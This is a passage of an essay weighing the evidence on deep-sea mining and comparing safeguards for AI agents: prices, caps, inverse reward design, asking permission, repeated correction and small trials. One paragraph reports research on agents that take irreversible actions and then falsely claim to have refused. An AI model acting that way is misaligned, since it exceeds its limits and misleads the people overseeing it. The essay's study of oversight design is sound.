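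The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the zone, replied within months in *Contributions to the discussion of novel detection of dark oxygen production* (2024), which cited a large body of research showing that deep-sea ecosystems consume oxygen. Downes, Cuesta and colleagues (2025) followed with a longer critique, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*. Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts, but Sweetman's team reported at most 0.95 volts and did not measure hydrogen, which the reaction would also produce. Five earlier studies in areas with nodules had found only oxygen consumption.

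Downes and colleagues think air got into the chambers. Oxygen in the chambers started at 161 to 246 micromoles per liter, compared with 145 to 159 in the surrounding water, so the crew probably hadn't flushed them properly. An air bubble of 0.1 to 0.2 liters, trapped at the surface, would explain even the largest rise. They also report that oxygen rose in chambers without nodules, which is the most damaging evidence because it doesn't depend on any theory of how nodules might split water.

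Several of these critics, including Downes, work for or with companies in this field, and The Metals Company is the first affiliation on the critique. Live Science's *'Dark oxygen' discovery on the seafloor is 'fundamentally at odds with thermodynamics'* reports that the same company had helped pay for Sweetman's research. Sweetman told Live Science that the team had "more than enough evidence" to answer the critics, some of it then under review at a journal. The team planned to return to the zone in May 2026 with two new landers. SAMS, the Scottish marine institute where Sweetman works, said the team would test whether the nodules produce electricity and whether a biochemical process or something else is responsible for the oxygen. The German biogeochemist Matthias Haeckel said in GPS Daily's *Scientists plan deep sea expedition to probe dark oxygen* that his own research had shown no hint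 of oxygen production, and that Sweetman would join a cruise at the end of the year to compare methods.

The evidence on recovery is much firmer. In 2023, researchers revisited a strip of seabed that a test machine had cleared of nodules in 1979. Daniel Jones, who led the expedition, told Oceanographic that the tracks looked very similar to when the machine made them, with an eight-meter-wide strip still bare. Many animals were scarcer there, although The Northern Miner's *Deep-sea mining scars last decades, but life returns* reports that smaller and more mobile creatures were coming back. In *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, Jones, Arias and colleagues (2025) conclude that communities in directly disturbed areas will remain altered, and they recommend an effective network of protected areas if mining goes ahead. As with this strip, people can learn things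 from a small test that they could not learn by waiting alone.

An invented example shows how likely harm must be to justify delaying for research. Suppose mining is worth 100, a year's delay costs 4% in interest, and mining might cause harm of 200, which a year of research would reveal. With a 5% chance of such harm, mining now has an expected value of 90, and waiting a year has one of about 91. Waiting is better if the chance exceeds roughly 3.7%. Given the state of the evidence, the oxygen claim might not reach that figure by itself, but it is only one possible function of the undescribed animals and slow-growing rocks. A year's delay also loses little because the metal stays where it is. Waiting for a cleared strip to recover fully would take much longer, since 44 years were not enough.

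### Who decides about the nodules

The International Seabed Authority, which countries set up under the UN's law of the sea convention, has been deciding whether to allow mining in the zone and on what conditions. The University of Liverpool's *Long-term impacts of deep-sea mining and first signs of biological recovery revealed* describes recovery as a key question in that decision. The United States never ratified the convention and issues its own permits under the 1980 Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, criticizes this route for letting companies bypass UN protections.

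In September 2026 two conservation groups sued the US ocean agency, NOAA, over its certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had not released any relevant material for public review, including studies of the effects. In November the government awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals in US waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre.

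Exploration is mostly reversible and can supply the information that makes waiting worthwhile, while commercial mining is irreversible. The Metals Company has applied for an exploration license and a commercial recovery permit together, and it expects NOAA's decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company has already explored parts of the zone for years under contracts with the Authority. But if NOAA grants both at once, it will have approved mining before seeing any results from the newly licensed exploration.

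## Which other safeguards reach what impact penalties miss?

A mining permit can charge a company for the damage it does, limit how much it takes, close some areas to it, or require it to stop if a survey finds harm. A designer could put similar conditions on an AI agent, alongside an impact penalty or instead of one. These safeguards differ considerably in how much someone must know about the resource in advance.

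### Charging for the loss

In the earlier example of a marsh that filters a town's water, draining a hectare earned 200 a year in wheat and made the town spend an extra 300 on treatment. An agent that loses 300 from its reward for each drained hectare leaves the marsh alone. Economists call such a charge on a firm a Pigouvian tax.

In 2011, farmers in part of Colorado's San Luis Valley began charging themselves a fee for the groundwater they pumped. Smith, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Responding to a Groundwater Crisis*, compared these farmers with neighbors who paid no fee and estimated that the fee cut pumping by about a third. Drought still lowered the aquifer in later years, because farmers could still pump as much as they were willing to pay for.

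In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a regulator who is unsure of firms' costs should set a price or a limit. A limit is better if harm rises steeply past some point, as when a lake suddenly turns murky, because a small mistake in the price can then do great damage.

A price also leaves out any value that nobody has measured yet. In 1990, an Indian official could have priced vultures by the cost of disposing of carcasses without them, but not by the human lives they saved.

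### Limits on what the agent may use

Under a cap, the agent picks the best plan that stays within a limit, such as 40 units of groundwater a year. It can't use a 41st unit, however high the price of wheat. The cap also protects whatever else depends on the water left in the ground, including benefits nobody has discovered.

But the limit has to be set at the right level. Canada had annual catch limits for the cod off Newfoundland throughout the 1980s, but they were too high because scientists had overestimated the stock. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the cod had collapsed.

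The best-known limits are the planetary boundaries, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, freshwater use and the loss of ozone. They put each boundary at the cautious end of the range in which they thought serious damage might begin. According to Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, people have crossed seven of the nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists four as high-risk: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidification, are at increasing risk. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026) reports that pressure is still rising on all seven. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles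 have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

Critics doubt that all of these boundaries mark real thresholds in nature. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012), in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, argued that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold, so a worldwide limit on them is partly arbitrary. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) made a similar argument about biodiversity, and worried that a boundary would make losses short of it look safe. Supporters reply that a boundary marks rising risk and doesn't have to coincide with a tipping point. That is a fair defense of the boundaries as warnings, but a weaker one of using them to control an optimizer, which will use up everything a limit allows if doing so raises its score.

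Global limits can also miss local disasters. The 2009 proposal allowed people to consume 4,000 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year. In 1980, irrigation around the Aral Sea consumed about 80 cubic kilometers, or 2% of that limit, which was enough to destroy the sea. We Don't Have Time mentions the same problem with airborne particles, whose global average can hide unsafe levels in some regions.

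*Earth Beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries* (Richardson et al., 2023) defines the boundary for synthetic chemicals differently from the others, setting a limit of zero on those released without adequate safety testing. A regulator can apply this rule without knowing what a chemical might damage. But CFCs would have passed any test that a chemist in 1930 was likely to think of.

### Aiming for enough

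In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to pursue it too, at the expense of people and nature. They want limits to shape AI systems' goals and recommend satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without trading one against another or pushing any single goal to the extreme. Their thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner edge marks what people need and whose outer edge marks the planetary boundaries.

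The valley with crops and wetland shows why the number of thresholds matters. An agent that only has to grow 6 units of crops could leave 8 units of wetland or none, since both outcomes meet its target. Adding a threshold of 7 units for the wetland rules out the second outcome, but whoever sets the thresholds has to know that the wetland needs one.

O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on energy and materials, and "compute budgets" that restrict how much computing AI may use. They want caps because of the rebound effect, in which owners of a factory that becomes more efficient tend to produce more instead of saving the resources. Although an agent with little energy can still drain a small marsh, these broad caps may protect hidden value better than the thresholds do, because they limit how much of anything the agent can drain, dig up or burn, including things its model leaves out.

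The paper contains no test of an AI system. Its case for giving an agent the Doughnut as a goal is mainly that a catastrophe is harder to imagine than with an agent told to maximize GDP. It also relies on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries, a position many economists dispute. In *Reviewing Studies of Degrowth* (2024), Savin and van den Bergh looked at 561 studies of degrowth, one branch of this field, and judged that almost 90% offered opinion instead of analysis. Critics add that growth pays for health care and cleaner technology, and that some rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, and Jason Hickel examined such countries in *Is Green Growth Happening?* (2023) and found that, at the rates achieved, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions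 by 95%.

A designer can use a cap without settling this dispute, because someone who favors growth can still support a limit on pumping from one aquifer.

### Treating the reward as a clue

The methods so far take the designer's list of goals and limits as given. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The probability that w is the true set of weights, given that the designer wrote down w̃, is

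P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ describes the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behavior would be if w were the true reward. β represents how skilled the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written.

In the experiment, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contain 5% lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior in training, so Alice's reward is no evidence that lava is harmless. It samples possible weights, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

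A harder version had no label for lava, and the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers. It still mostly avoided the lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. When a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The robot that took the reward literally probably did worse because the classifier labeled some lava as target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer Alice's wishes from behavior planned on the classifier's labels, which is harder than working from the raw numbers.

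The method protects things that are new to the agent, so it may not protect a wetland if the agent was trained around wetlands. Suppose a farm agent assigns equal probability to the loss of a wetland doing people 5 units of harm or none. Draining earns 10 and dry ground earns 9, as in the four-state valley. The designer could have written a reward for crops alone or one that also protects wetlands. If the training valleys had no wetlands, both rewards would have produced the same behavior, and the probability that the wetland matters stays at 50%. If the training valleys did have wetlands and the designer still chose crops alone, that probability falls to about 2% with β at 1. A designer who regards wetlands as wasteland therefore gives the agent strong evidence that they are worthless.

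Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected the agent would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) did this by having the designer compare possible reward functions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) built on that work but still tested it in a 12 × 12 gridworld, which is far simpler than a river basin.

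### Asking before changing anything

An agent can also ask a person what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into free features, which the agent may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until a person gives permission.

Asking about every feature would exhaust the person's patience, so the agent ignores features that its best plan would never change, whatever the answers to its other questions. It then picks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a farm agent has a safe plan worth 5. With permission, it could raise that to 10 by draining a marsh or to 9 by removing a hedge, but it may ask about only one. If it asks about the hedge when the owner would have allowed only the draining, it misses out on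 5. With the opposite mistake it misses out on 4, so it asks about the marsh.

In 1,500 trials, a simulated robot crossed a 6 × 6 room with ten carpets that it might not be allowed to dirty. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and in less time. It beat a simpler method most clearly when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. Every room had a path without carpets, but a farm may have no plan that leaves all soil and water unchanged. The same researchers, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, addressed this problem in 2020 in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, where the agent asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

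Waiting for permission by default protects undiscovered value better than asking the owner does. The marsh is safe while the agent waits, even if nobody knows that it feeds the wells. Once the agent asks, the owner may well answer that it's only a marsh. The 2018 method also assumes that the agent has a complete model of its world, so the agent can't ask about anything the model leaves out.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses in which situations to seek feedback and in what form. It can ask a person for approval, a correction or a demonstration, or track where the person looks. A classifier then extends the feedback to similar situations. In a world with vases, avoiding damage raised the robot's average cost of reaching its goal to 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the vases.

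However, this robot starts by assuming that all its actions are harmless, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. The tests also used simulated people who gave accurate answers, and counted only immediate side effects. A supervisor who judged only immediate effects would approve a well that takes decades to dry up a river.

Language-model agents can ask in plain words but don't reliably do so. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that none of its trained agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Simple instructions can help with the related skill of stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that instructions about when to quit made agents substantially safer.

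### Correcting the objective along the way

People can also let an agent start with a flawed objective and correct the objective as problems appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let people replace the robot's proxy objective, or switch the robot off, at regular checks. If people can assume nothing about the robot's behavior between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If left on, it might destroy a thousand hectares of wetland before the first check to produce one more sack of wheat, because even one sack raises its score.

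The result is better for an efficient robot, which gives up something people want only to get as much as possible of what its proxy rewards. People should then fill the proxy with the attributes that have the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from one more unit of the budget:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the crops-and-wetland valley, where C is the sum of squares, the sensitivity is 1/(2c) for crops and 1/(2w) for wetland. With 3 units of crops and 8 of wetland, the sensitivities are 1/6 and 1/16, so crops belong in the proxy. As long as the robot stays close to this state, any change that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

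How close the robot stays to the maximum value depends on its speed and the time between checks. With 7 units of crops and 7.14 of wetland, the valley is worth 14.14, almost the maximum. If the robot adds one unit of crops before the next check, the total falls to 14. If it adds three, the wetland is gone and the total is 10.

Small steps guarantee improvement, but they may stop short of the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach it by combining correction with a freeze on everything else. At each check, they put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all others fixed. Here is an example with three attributes and the same budget of 100:

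| | Crops | Wetland | Fish | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| After round 1 | 6.48 | 4 | 6.48 | 16.96 |
| After round 2 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 6.48 | 17.25 |
| After round 3 | 5.39 | 5.96 | 5.96 | 17.30 |

The best possible total is 17.32. But this works only if people know at every check what a little more wetland is worth. If nobody has connected the wetland with the village wells, its sensitivity looks like zero. It then goes into the proxy as the least sensitive attribute, with no weight, and the robot trades it away for crops. People can correct this only after they notice the loss. India corrected its mistake about diclofenac only after most of its vultures had died.

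### Trying it on a small scale

A trial can reveal a loss while it is still small. In adaptive management, managers of a river or fishery treat each policy as an experiment, measure the results and adjust.

One such experiment took place off northwestern Australia, where trawlers were catching fewer of the most valuable fish. Scientists didn't know whether the nets took too many fish or ruined their seabed habitat. In the 1980s, Keith Sainsbury and colleagues persuaded managers to close some areas to trawling and leave another open. Over five years, the valuable fish and small seabed animals increased where trawling had stopped and declined where it continued. This suggested that the sponges and other growth that trawlers had been tearing up had a value missing from the catch records, because the fish depended on them.

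Trials on the Colorado River also corrected mistaken beliefs. In 1996, operators released a week-long flood from Glen Canyon Dam to rebuild sandbars downstream. Scientists had expected most of the sand to come from the riverbed, but much of it came from existing sandbars. Operators therefore timed later floods to follow storms that washed in new sand. A 2008 flood led to a boom in trout, which threaten a rare native fish, the humpback chub. Melis, Walters and Korman (2015) describe these results in *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon*.

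Such successes are rare. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), the ecologist Carl Walters counted about 100 attempts at adaptive management and judged most of them failures because nobody carried out the experiment. The projects often lacked money for monitoring, and officials disliked admitting they were unsure.

A farm agent could pump a marsh dry for one season, while sensors monitor the village wells, before people let it dig permanent drains. People should choose and read the sensors themselves, since the agent's model may not include the wells. One season may be too short, however. If the water level in a well normally varies by about 20 centimeters from year to year, and draining the marsh lowers it by 10, telling the effect from chance takes about 16 years of readings. Some harm also doesn't appear on a small scale, so a trial with a few thousand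 refrigerators would not have revealed what CFCs do to the ozone layer.

| Safeguard | Unweighted value | Undiscovered value | Unmodelled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Protects it if λ is high enough | Covers the resource itself but misses indirect harm | Protects it only by luck |
| Price in the objective | Protects it against small losses | No protection | No protection |
| Cap on a named resource | Protects it if the limit is right | Protects benefits that depend on the capped quantity | No protection |
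| Cap on total energy or materials | Some protection, because the agent can do less | Some protection | Some protection |
| Inverse reward design | Protects features that were absent from training | Protects new features but not familiar ones | Helps only if the raw observations look new |
| Asking first | Protects it if the person asked cares | Protects it until someone gives permission | No protection |
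| Repeated correction | Protects it if checks are frequent enough | Helps only after people notice the loss | Helps only after people notice the loss |
| Small trials with monitoring | Shows how large the loss would be | Can reveal it if the effect is quick and clear | Can reveal it if people measure the right thing |
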